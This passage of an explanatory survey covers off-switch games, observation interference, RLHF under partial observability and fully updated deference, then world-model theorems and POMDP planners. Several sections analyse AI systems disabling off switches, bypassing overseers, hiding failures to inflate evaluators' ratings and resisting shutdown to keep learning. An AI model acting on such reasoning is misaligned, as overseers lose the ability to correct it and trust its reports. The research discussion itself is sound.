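Here $\pi(u)$ is the probability that she lets the AI act, $\pi'(u)$ is the slope of that probability, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is larger when the AI is more uncertain and when her choice responds more strongly to $u$. The second is what the AI would lose if she overruled it at random.

Later work drops some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the AI estimates the human's preferences from what she communicates, reaches a similar conclusion to the original. The AI never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if she isn't, it will disable the switch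 unless it is uncertain about her preferences.

Designers might therefore want to make an AI more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this strengthens the AI's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### When neither side sees everything

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. A real AI may have read files or run tests that its overseer hasn't seen, so Garber and colleagues let each side see only part of the state in their partially observable off-switch game.

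In their File Deletion Game, an AI has obtained some code to delete files from a person's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The code is of a legacy or a modern type, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
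|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always defers, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running it is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and +2 with version 2.0, so she allows it only with version 2.0. The expected payoff is 1.

The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. Legacy code then has an average payoff of $(3-1)/2=1$. Modern code has an average payoff of 2.5, because the human runs it with version 2.0 and refuses it with version 1.0. The overall expected payoff is 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of policies, so even a perfectly rational human can do better with an AI that sometimes bypasses her.

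The gain arises because, when the code is legacy, the human would be wrong with either version. She would turn down a gain of 3 with version 1.0 and accept a loss of 1 with version 2.0. She can now also infer that the code is modern when the AI defers, which Garber and colleagues describe as implicit communication, but this doesn't add to the gain here because she makes the same choices as before. If the AI could tell her the type of code, it could always defer, and the expected payoff would be 2.

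Garber and colleagues prove that deference is simple in the limiting cases where either the AI's or the human's signal is redundant, meaning that it adds nothing about the state to what the other's signal already reveals. There is an optimal plan in which the AI always defers if its own signal is redundant, and one in which the AI never defers if the human's signal is redundant. In both cases the better-informed side can make every decision, even if it doesn't know the full state. The AI's signal is redundant in the original off-switch game.

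The same reasoning applies to messages. The AI can always defer to the human if it can tell her everything it has observed, and it never needs to defer if she can tell it everything she has observed.

### More information and less deference

These limiting cases suggest that an AI would defer more if its overseer knew more or if it knew less itself. Garber and colleagues show that either change can have the opposite effect. In a variant of the File Deletion Game, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code. The AI still sees only the type of code:

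| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. She allows the code with version 2.0 and refuses it otherwise, because running it with a version 1 system has an average payoff of −0.75. The best plan is for the AI always to defer, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

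Now suppose she sees the full version number. She also allows the code with version 1.1, where it is worth +0.5 on average. If the code is type B, this raises the total payoff across the three versions from 3 to 6. But if the code is type A, allowing it with version 1.1 loses 2, and the total from deferring falls from 3 to 1. Running type A code without asking gives a total of $1-2+3=2$, so the AI stops asking about it. The AI defers half as often as before, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

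An AI may also defer less when it has less information. In another example, an assistant decides whether to fix bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it acts alone only when there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases, and the expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

Limited communication has equally irregular effects. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI may observe any of three things. If it can't send any information, it always defers. If it can send one of two messages, it can report the two unlikely observations to the human and act alone on the likely one. When each unlikely observation has a probability of 5 per cent, the AI then defers only 10 per cent of the time, though the expected payoff rises from 7.5 to 9.75. With a third message, it can report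 every observation and always defer, which raises the expected payoff to 10.25. In a different game, removing the human's ability to send a one-bit message reduces how often the AI defers from 40 per cent of the time to 20 per cent.

These effects occur because new information lets the pair act in combinations of cases that they couldn't previously separate from the rest. The best new combination may require the AI to defer more often or less often.

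Measured by the human's payoff in the model, an AI that defers less under these optimal plans does no harm, because the plans maximise that payoff. Garber and colleagues worry that a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, in which case she could regret losing the chance to intervene. The concern is reasonable, because an off switch is most useful when the designers have got the AI's goal wrong. But Garber and colleagues built their examples to prove that such effects are possible, and leave open how often these would arise in practice.

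The same reversals can occur if the human ignores what she could learn from the AI's decision to defer. Giving her more information can then make the outcome worse, as it did for the friend who saw the forecast. In one of the paper's examples, the expected payoff is 1/3 when she sees her part of the state in full and 1/2 when she sees a coarser version of it. An AI that shared her goal would then have a reason to show her less.

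### Assistants that control what the human sees

*The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, connects the off-switch problem with two others. An assistant may interfere with what a human observes, and people may train an AI while seeing only part of what it did.

An assistant that shares a human's goal usually benefits from keeping her informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant installs software on a machine with logging turned off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she expects to lose 0.5 by running it, so she doesn't. If the assistant turns on logging, she runs the experiment only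 when the installation has worked, for an expected payoff of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns on logging, even though this reveals when its installation has failed.

Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effects on the world and the immediate reward but give the human a more informative signal, in Blackwell's sense. They find three reasons why even an assistant that shares her goal might interfere:

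- **It knows something it can't tell her.** Suppose she is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her system. If it can't send her a message, it should hide the incompatible ones.
- **It wants to learn her preferences.** Suppose she cares a lot about one feature of a computer and little about another, but the available machines differ only in the second. By making them appear to differ in the first, the assistant can learn something from her choice that it will need later.
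- **She makes mistakes.** A shorter summary may help her choose better than a full account.

The first reason depends on how we define interference. If the human knows that the assistant always hides incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if some of its individual actions do. The assistant doesn't need such actions if it has no private information or can send her unlimited free messages.

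The second reason remains even when the human knows the assistant's policy, because she chooses whatever gives her the best immediate result instead of using her choice to send a message. It disappears if she responds optimally or if the two can communicate freely.

The third can arise even if neither has private information. Suppose she must choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. She can read a summary, which identifies the better setting, or a manual, which also gives its value. If she chooses each setting with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value, she averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. When she learns that the better setting is worth only 1, she chooses less carefully, and she loses more from this than she gains from choosing more carefully when it is worth 7.

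Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products, each with one attribute that the human could see and another that the assistant might see. The assistant could hide products before the human chose. When she chose almost at random, it did best to hide four of the five and in effect choose for her. As she became more rational, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. The assistant had reason to hide more products when it had more private information. If it had none, it did worse with every product it hid.

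If the human knows the assistant's policy, she can still form well-calibrated beliefs, but she will be less certain. Emmons and colleagues therefore call this behaviour interference rather than deception.

### Training on what people can see

The assistants in these games pursue what the human actually wants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train AI models, has people compare examples of a system's behaviour and trains the system to behave like the examples they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when these people see only part of the behaviour. If what they see depends only on what happened, with no random noise, the training rewards the system for how good its behaviour looks to them.

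Suppose a completed task is worth 10 and a failed one 0. An evaluator who sees no sign of failure thinks the task succeeded with probability 0.8, so she rates it at 8. The ratings can then reward two kinds of undesirable behaviour:

| What the system does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Fails and shows it | 0 | 0 |
| Fails and hides it | 0 | 8 |
| Succeeds without proof | 10 | 8 |
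| Succeeds and spends 1 on proving it | 9 | 9 |

Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for hiding a failure so that the evaluator overestimates the result, and overjustification for putting too much effort into impressing the evaluator. They prove that any policy that maximises apparent value but isn't truly optimal must show at least one of the two when compared with the truly optimal policy.

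The problem arises because the evaluator's beliefs don't take account of the policy that produced what she sees. If she knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average. A more practical remedy might be for the training method to account for what she could see and what she believed. But even if the method models her beliefs exactly, her choices are not always enough to identify what she wants. The remaining ambiguity may be harmless or large enough to permit arbitrarily bad results.

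If an overseer relies on what an AI shows her when deciding whether to switch it off, an AI that has learned to look good can defer to her with little risk that she will stop it.

### Assumptions behind the off-switch results

The results about deference rely on several assumptions, and the game with payoffs of +3 and −2 shows why they matter.

- **Shared payoffs.** Suppose the AI's goal wrongly values the bad case at +1 instead of −2. It expects 2 from acting at once and only 1.5 from deferring, because the human will stop it in the bad case.
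- **Free feedback.** If asking the human lowers the payoff by more than 1, acting at once is better. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results of the original game need feedback to be free.
- **A rational human.** Garber and colleagues' main results assume that she makes the best use of what she knows, and even then the AI sometimes bypasses her.
- **One step.** The AI has one decision to make and no chance to learn more first.

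The last assumption is especially important because an AI that runs for a long time can learn about its overseer in other ways.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. If it could find out on its own whether $u$ was +3 or −2, this plan would be worth 1.5, as much as deferring to a perfect overseer. If the overseer made the wrong choice one time in ten, deferring would be worth only 1.25. The human's information is valuable to the AI only to the extent that the AI can't get it elsewhere.

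Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is correct and that its programmers' behaviour is evidence of which. While pursuing the first, it sees them move to switch it off and concludes that the first is wrong and the other two are equally likely to be correct. A compromise between those two would score 4 out of 10, say, while the programmers could score 6 without the AI because they know which one is correct. The AI therefore prefers shutdown to compromising. But it would rather avoid shutdown if it could then work out which function was correct and score 10. Expecting to learn this gives it a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned everything.

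How much this matters depends on what the AI would eventually believe. If it would learn what people want, they might no longer need the switch. But its starting assumptions could rule out the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. Such an AI would accept correction about the colour, but it could never learn that people don't want the paperclips.

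Making the AI believe it can't learn from people doesn't solve the problem. As Arbital points out, the AI defers only if it thinks people's behaviour reflects the correct goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If no observation could resolve its uncertainty, it would average over the remaining possibilities and act as though it had a single fixed goal.

Some defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the objection asks for something impossible, because a rational learner can't keep treating someone as a source of new information after learning everything she has to teach. They see the real problem as choosing starting assumptions that lead the AI to the right goal. Critics can accept this and still object, because they wanted the off switch as a safeguard in case those assumptions were wrong.

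Another reply is that the AI can learn without disabling its switch. In Arbital's example, programmers who agreed that the AI would soon score 10 would leave it running. The AI has a reason to resist only if it expects them to stop it when it thinks they shouldn't. The objection then applies to fewer cases, but it still applies to the most important one, in which the programmers rightly think the AI is learning the wrong goal and the AI is confident that it isn't.

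Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even an AI that knows exactly what a human wants may have reason to defer to her, because she may know a crucial fact about the world that it doesn't. But if the AI also observes everything she observes, it learns nothing new from her signal, so by Garber and colleagues' result it never needs to defer.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two ways an AI might come to defer for reasons other than the value of the human's information. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that certain learning algorithms can keep repeated interruptions from distorting what they learn, though this is guaranteed only in the long run. Paul Christiano has proposed that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make deference a stable disposition. An AI with that disposition would defer even when it expected to learn nothing from its overseer.

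## From the value of information to a drive for accurate world models

An AI that expects to learn what people want has a reason to resist shutdown until it has done so, because the knowledge would help it achieve its goal. The same reasoning underlies the broader claim that agents with almost any goal will want an accurate model of the world. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom come close to making this claim in the founding papers on instrumental goals.

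### What Omohundro and Bostrom claim

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The abstract covers modelling one's own operation, self-improvement, clear goals, rational economic behaviour, protection of the utility function, self-protection, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources. A later summary by Omohundro lists self-protection, resource acquisition, replication, goal preservation, efficiency and self-improvement. Neither list includes a separate drive to model the world outside the system.

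In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he explains why nearly every system will have a "strong drive to model itself very carefully". A system that can rewrite its own code may permanently improve its performance, but if it accidentally changes its goals, it may act badly by its present standards for the rest of its existence. It should therefore understand itself before it makes changes. The planner had the same reason to find out what the valley was worth before developing it.

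The talk discusses beliefs about the world only through the expected utility theorem. Omohundro presents the theorem as showing that others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational in this sense. Even an AI that did could have false beliefs, like the agent that assumed its hearing was 85 per cent accurate when it was only 65 per cent.

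Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, comes closer to the broader claim. He argues that many agents will seek cognitive enhancement because better reasoning usually leads to better decisions, and that for similar reasons they "will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information". He doesn't extend this claim to all information. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. Knowledge takes time to acquire and resources to store and process, and some goals involve being ignorant of certain facts. If nobody will offer an agent bets, it has no strong reason to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs.

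Bostrom's extreme case is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Once attached, it has little left to decide, like the agent with only one lever.

In a footnote, Bostrom connects his claim to the theorem that the value of information is never negative, and warns that the theorem relies on assumptions that often fail. One assumption is that agents don't value knowledge for its own sake. An agent that does may seek facts it will never use, which the usual formula would count as worthless. The theorem also assumes that agents aren't transparent to one another, and we saw in the card game that an agent can be worse off when others know it has information.

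In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put only the resource part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics. They argue that resources can only increase an agent's freedom of action, so it will take them when they are easy enough to get, unless it has a specific reason not to. In their model, the result of every action is certain, and the agent picks the best sequence of actions that its resources allow. The agent has nothing to find out, so the model doesn't support a drive for knowledge.

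### The argument, step by step

Good's theorem can serve as the first premise of an argument for the broader claim:

1. Free information never lowers the expected value that an expected-utility maximiser can achieve.
2. For almost any goal, some information would change what the agent does for the better.
3. A more accurate model of the world provides such information.
4. The gain is larger than what the agent gives up to improve its model.
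5. An agent in this position will recognise the gain and pursue it.

The first premise holds under Good's assumptions, but "never lowers" allows the information to have zero value. Tarsney's formal version of the argument goes further by considering all possible goals, though it also concerns free information.

The second premise depends on the environment as well as the goal. Suppose an agent wants only to keep a button pressed. If nothing is likely to move the button, the agent needs to know little more than where it is. If people may take the button away, the same narrow goal gives the agent a reason to learn about them.

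#### A false model that loses nothing

Under the third premise, accuracy in general is useful, but an agent gains only from accuracy that affects its decisions. For example, an agent in the one-shot tiger problem with two free growls might be certain that its hearing is right 95 per cent of the time, when the true figure is the usual 85. It would be too confident after two agreeing growls, but it would still open a door only when the growls agree, as it would with a correct model, so it would lose nothing. Any belief about the accuracy of its hearing between about 76 per cent and just under 100 would lead to the same choices.

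The mistake does harm if the agent hears only one growl. It is then 95 per cent sure where the tiger is and opens the other door, when it should leave. The true expected value of opening that door is −6.5. Whether the error does harm can therefore depend on the decision the agent faces, so an agent that will face many different decisions has more reason to correct it.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that the models engineers build may represent different parts of the world, at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decision-making.

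#### When to stop measuring

Even useful accuracy may not be worth its price. Suppose an agent has to estimate a number it knows nothing about, and loses utility equal to the square of its error. It can take independent measurements, each with an error variance of 1, but each lowers its utility by 0.01. If it averages $n$ of them, it expects to lose

$$\frac1n+0.01\,n,$$

which is lowest at $n=10$. The agent then stops, with a typical error of about 0.3. If errors mattered a hundred times as much, it would take 100 measurements and get the typical error down to 0.1. With free measurements it would never have a reason to stop.

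Bostrom uses this last possibility to argue that even a very limited goal can produce unlimited effort. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might make them, then keep checking that it had succeeded and gathering resources for more checks, as long as it had nothing better to do. The example works only if checking uses up nothing else the agent values, because the benefit of each further check shrinks steeply. He also argues that an agent with fairly unbounded goals would value cognitive enhancement very highly if it could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it liked.

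#### Judging a model from the inside

Thorstad's distinction between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will pursue casts doubt on the last premise. Models raise a further difficulty, because an agent has to use its current model to estimate the value of improving it. Expected-utility maximisation therefore gives an agent a reason to resolve the doubts it has, but not to look for errors it has ruled out. For example, the agent that is certain its hearing is right 95 per cent of the time sees no value in a hearing test, even though, if it will hear only one growl, a test that revealed the true figure would save it 6.5 on average.

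### Good regulators that know nothing

A different line of research starts from an agent's competence. Perhaps an agent that performs well enough must already have a world model, whether or not it set out to acquire one.

The best-known result of this kind is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. As *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains, the theorem proves that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always does the same thing in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this assignment of actions to states as the model. People often cite the theorem as proof of a much stronger claim, that anything capable of controlling a system must in some sense be a model of that system.

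The weakness is that the policy may assign the same action to every state. Suppose the controller of a tomato greenhouse can either open the vents, which lets the temperature follow the weather, or seal the building and refrigerate it to a constant 5°C. Sealing it minimises entropy, so a perfect regulator always does so and needs no information about the weather. This also kills the tomatoes, because a low-entropy result is predictable but not necessarily good. The theorem gives a rule for acting but puts no bound on how well that rule would predict anything.

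### Robust agents and causal models

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to keep doing well when its environment changes. A causal model, in their sense, specifies which variables directly affect which others and with what probabilities. It predicts what will happen if someone intervenes, which a record of how often things occur together does not.

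Their agent makes a single decision, such as classifying an image or placing a bet, that doesn't affect the parts of the environment its utility depends on. The best decision must depend on how the environment works. The agent also has to find a good policy for every "local intervention", which changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, and for every random mixture of such interventions.

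A switch and a lamp illustrate how an observer could extract the model. The agent bets at even odds on whether the lamp is on, without seeing either. Someone sets the switch to "up" with probability $p$, which the agent knows, and otherwise forces the lamp off. If the lamp comes on with probability $\theta$ when the switch is up, the best bet is "on" when $p\theta > 1/2$. If an optimal agent changes its bet as $p$ passes 0.625, the observer can calculate that $\theta=0.5/0.625=0.8$. If the agent bets "off" whenever someone sets the switch to "down", the lamp must be on at most half the time in that case, compared with 80% of the time when the switch is up, so the switch affects the lamp.

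Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, one can recover the exact causal model of everything that influences the utility from optimal policies. If the policies fall slightly short of optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find approximately optimal policies after such changes.

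The word "almost" allows for some finely tuned exceptions. For example, a variable might change the spread of the agent's utility without changing its average. An expected-utility maximiser would never act differently because of that variable, so the agent can be optimal without knowing that it exists. The larger limitation is that the agent must cope with every mixture of interventions, which is much more than we usually mean by calling an agent robust.

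### General agents and transition probabilities

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment is an MDP with no rewards, finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the state, can get from any state to any other, and follows a deterministic policy that depends on its goal. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

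The proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. Suppose pushing a door opens it with probability 0.7, and the door closes again after each push. The agent can first press a red button, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or a blue button, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. Blue gives the better chance of success at $k=6$ (0.65), and red does at $k=7$ (0.62). An optimal agent therefore switches from blue to red between $k=6$ and $k=7$, and an observer can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten.

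The agent would make the same choices if the probability of opening were anything from about 0.645 to 0.742, so it needs to know the figure only to within that range. Goals with more pushes would narrow the range. In general, for a transition with true probability $P$, the theorem guarantees an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 1/2 and the failure rate is 10 per cent, the error is at most about 0.105 for goals of 51 steps and 0.011 for goals of 5,001 steps. An agent with a failure rate of 90 per cent would need to handle goals of 451 steps to guarantee the same 0.105 bound. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays at or below 90 per cent on very long goals.

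The guarantee is weak for rare events. If $P$ is 1 in 1,000, then for goals of 51 steps and a failure rate of 10 per cent, it allows an error of about 0.007. That is almost seven times $P$, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's policy can be optimal for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, yet imply no bounds on the transition probabilities. They conclude that short-sighted agents don't need a world model. Such an agent may still need to know which action is more likely to work, but not whether the chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10.

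Real agents won't meet the same standard on every goal, so the researchers also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing for these agents. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### When part of the world is hidden

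*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to POMDPs, where the agent can't see the state directly, and to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin between the alternatives, and its choices would reveal nothing. With $P$ at 1/2, a failure rate of 10 per cent and goals of 201 steps, the new bound is about 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for the earlier one.

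This applies even to an agent that sees nothing, because the goals concern the hidden states and the agent can achieve one without knowing it. It can do as well as possible by using all its knowledge to choose the correct button, then moving at random until it has visited the relevant state often enough. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

The result fails in extreme cases if the agent's goals concern only what it observes. For example, when every state looks the same, every policy is equally good and the agent needs no model. The same distinction between goals about the world and goals about observations determined which power-seeking theorems applied to POMDPs.

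In a 2026 extension, *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of the agent's observations instead of the hidden states. The agent must be optimal for a sufficiently rich class of goals, and the environment must allow resets. Testing the agent's policy repeatedly requires putting it in the same position again, but when states are hidden, the agent seldom returns to the same belief. Resets let an observer try to reproduce the same history. Waiting for an exact repetition takes a very long time, so Goyal and Yadav also accept histories that lead to approximately the same belief. They report that this adds only a small, bounded error and exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

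### Having a model and seeking a better one

These theorems show that someone could work out facts about the environment from a sufficiently competent agent's policy, but not that the agent will try to improve its model. Richens and colleagues stress that this doesn't establish how the agent uses the information, such as whether it plans with it, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The information may have entered the policy during training, without the agent choosing to investigate anything. An agent can also have a drive to learn about its environment before it has an accurate model, like a newcomer to a city who has every reason to learn the streets but doesn't yet know them.

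The theorems do support a drive for accurate world models in an agent that needs to succeed at a wide range of long tasks and whose model isn't yet good enough. Such an agent can't reach that level of competence without better information. An agent that wants to press a button once doesn't need that competence, but an agent with a single final goal can. For example, an agent whose only goal is to keep a factory running for fifty years will have to deal with suppliers, breakdowns, floods and changes in the law, and a mistake about any of these could matter.

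How long the drive lasts depends on the environment. The theorems for general agents assume that transition probabilities never change. In such a world, an agent can reach a point where a more accurate model isn't worth the effort of acquiring it. If the world keeps changing, the agent's model goes out of date and it has to keep learning.

So the case for the drive is strongest for agents with long-term goals in complex, changing environments, where the best action depends on facts they are unsure of and can investigate easily without provoking others. Even these agents would want accuracy only where it might affect their decisions, so the factory manager would study floods but could remain wrong about the age of the universe.

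## Do planners and trained agents gather information as the theory says?

Solving the Bellman equation over beliefs takes too long for most large problems, so practical systems have to estimate when gathering information is worthwhile, and some common shortcuts get this badly wrong.

### Planners that expect the answer for nothing

QMDP is a popular shortcut that assumes the agent is unsure of the state now but will see it from the next move on. The planner first solves the fully observed problem, which gives the value $Q^*(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It then scores each action by the average

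$$\sum_s b(s)\,Q^*(s,a)$$

and takes the one with the highest score.

In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that could see through the doors would collect 10 on every move, for a discounted total of 100. For that agent, opening the right door is worth $10+90=100$, opening the tiger's door $-100+90=-10$, and listening $-1+90=89$. QMDP averages these values over the agent's belief. At even odds, opening a door scores 45 and listening scores 89, so QMDP listens, but only because its calculation assumes the tiger will be visible on the next move whatever the agent does now. If the agent could also rest for a reward of 0, resting would score 90, so QMDP would rest on every move and learn and collect nothing. The optimal policy would still be worth about 8.5.

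Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, prove that planners of this kind fall short whenever the benefit of a purely informative action exceeds its penalty. They claim that such planners never listen for the tiger. In their version, opening the right door is worth 100, opening the tiger's door 0 and listening −1, and listening always reveals where the tiger is. If the game ends when a door opens, the QMDP formula gives listening 99 and guessing 50, so QMDP would listen and the claim seems too strong for it. The claim does hold for systems trained to copy an expert who can see the state, because that expert never listens.

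The other example shows the problem better. A drone starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid and gets a reward of 100 for entering the cell that contains a car. Moving subtracts 1 from the reward, and rising to see the whole grid subtracts 2. If the car is equally likely to be in any of the other eight cells, QMDP scores moving at 98 and rising at 97.5, so the drone moves without looking first. Moving is worth much less than 98, because the drone may use up its budget before it finds the car.

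QMDP can still be useful as a first guess that a longer calculation corrects. Shani compared it in this role with an estimate that counts the value of sensing. This estimate treats the most likely state as the real one and allows an action only if it is possible in every state not yet ruled out. Sensing helps by ruling out states that disagree with the assumed one.

In a maze where the agent could inspect hard crossings from a distance, the planner settled on a policy in 3.8 seconds with the new estimate and 53.7 with QMDP. In a large version of the Wumpus world, where the agent has to take readings in many places to find a safe path, it took 37 seconds with the new estimate and 247 with QMDP. But QMDP was faster when a robot only had to work out its position from nearby walls, taking 0.2 seconds compared with 83 for the new estimate. QMDP's times exclude its initial solution of the fully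 observed problem, so they somewhat understate how long it took.

### Searches that run out of simulations

Other planners simulate possible futures. POMCP, a widely used one, repeatedly draws a state from the agent's belief, simulates a series of actions and signals starting from that state, and records the reward. It simulates actions more often if they have done well so far, but also tries some it has rarely simulated. With unlimited simulations, it would find the true value of gathering information.

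Pokharel (2024) shows in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* that a planner with limited computation tends to miss benefits that come late. In the paper's example, an agent is in one of two hallways that look the same. At the far end of each are a star worth 100 and a trap worth −100, but their positions are swapped between the hallways. A short side passage contains a sign that identifies the hallway. Every other action gives only −1, so the agent should read the sign first.

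The sign helps only if the agent later turns the right way. Until the search has found which turn goes with which sign, simulations that visit the sign end at the star and the trap about equally often, just like those that skip it, but take longer. The star is at least eight moves from the sign. With five actions to choose from at each move, a random simulation follows any given eight-move sequence about once in 390,000 tries. In the tiger problem, the reward can come two moves after the first growl, so the search finds it easily.

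Pokharel's correction adds a bonus for reducing entropy. The search now favours the action with the highest value of

$$Q(b,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(b)}{N(b,a)}}+e\,\frac{\Delta H}{\sqrt{\log N(b,a)}}.$$

Here $Q(b,a)$ is the average reward found so far, $N$ counts visits to a belief or action, and $\Delta H$ is the largest reduction in entropy found after the action. The constants $c$ and $e$ set the weight of each bonus, and both bonuses fade as visits accumulate. Over 100 runs, the average results were:

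| | POMCP | With entropy bonus | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hallway, total reward | 4.9 | 82.4 | 88 |
| Short hallway, discounted | 2.0 | 28.4 | 44.8 |
| Longer hallway, total reward | 12.6 | 52.7 | 86 |
| Longer hallway, discounted | 5.5 | −0.1 | 38.5 |

In the short hallway, POMCP never went to read the sign. Even when it started one step away from the sign, its average reward was −36, compared with 90 for the new method. In the longer hallway, the new method reached the star in 95 per cent of runs, compared with 62 per cent for POMCP, but the new method's discounted reward was lower because it wandered so much on the way.

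Pokharel suggests that better settings might stop the wandering. The wandering may occur partly because the bonus fades slowly. With $e=500$, as in these experiments, and natural logarithms, the bonus for finding out which hallway it is falls from about 161 after 100 visits to about 93 after a million, which is still nearly as much as the star is worth. The evidence also comes from a single task designed to expose POMCP's weakness.

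Laouar and colleagues' planner, VOIMCP, saves simulations by ignoring signals that hardly matter, rather than encouraging the agent to look. It considers two versions of each action, one in which the agent will respond to the next signal and one in which it won't. It plans a separate response to each signal only if doing so raises the estimated value by more than a set fraction $\kappa$. Ignoring signals leaves fewer branches to explore, so the planner can search further ahead.

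The three test tasks were tracking a moving target, collecting valuable rocks with noisy sensors, and catching a target with a robot that could receive any of about 1.5 million readings. Each planner had between 100 and 1,000 simulations per decision, and results were averaged over 1,000 trials. VOIMCP earned the most reward on all three tasks, and a search with a bonus for the entropy of observations earned the least. On the rock task, even a planner that ignored all future observations beat the standard search. Letting $\kappa$ shrink as simulations accumulated added at most another 2.5 to 4.1 per cent.

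The method comes with a guarantee that its loss from ignoring signals is at most

$$\kappa\,\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. This is reassuring only for very small $\kappa$. In the tiger problem with $\kappa=0.01$, it allows a loss of 100, though the optimal value is only about 8.5.

VOIMCP probably wouldn't solve the hallway problem. If a search hasn't yet found that a signal is useful, its estimate of the signal's value is low, which makes VOIMCP even less likely to explore responses to it. Laouar and colleagues acknowledge this risk and expect the method to work best when the number of possible histories is the main obstacle.

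### Teaching a network that optimal value is convex

Neural networks can learn to estimate the value of each belief by trial and error, but the usual training doesn't ensure that their estimates are convex. Convexity makes free information worth having. On the tiger problem with perfect hearing, *Convex Is Back* found that most of the ordinary trained networks it inspected violated convexity. At some beliefs, such a network can value hearing a free signal less than not hearing it.

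The paper tries two kinds of remedy. A "hard" method restricts the network's weights so that its estimate of the value function must be convex, while "soft" methods penalise violations of convexity during training. The soft methods detect violations by comparing values at several beliefs or by using the value function's slope or curvature.

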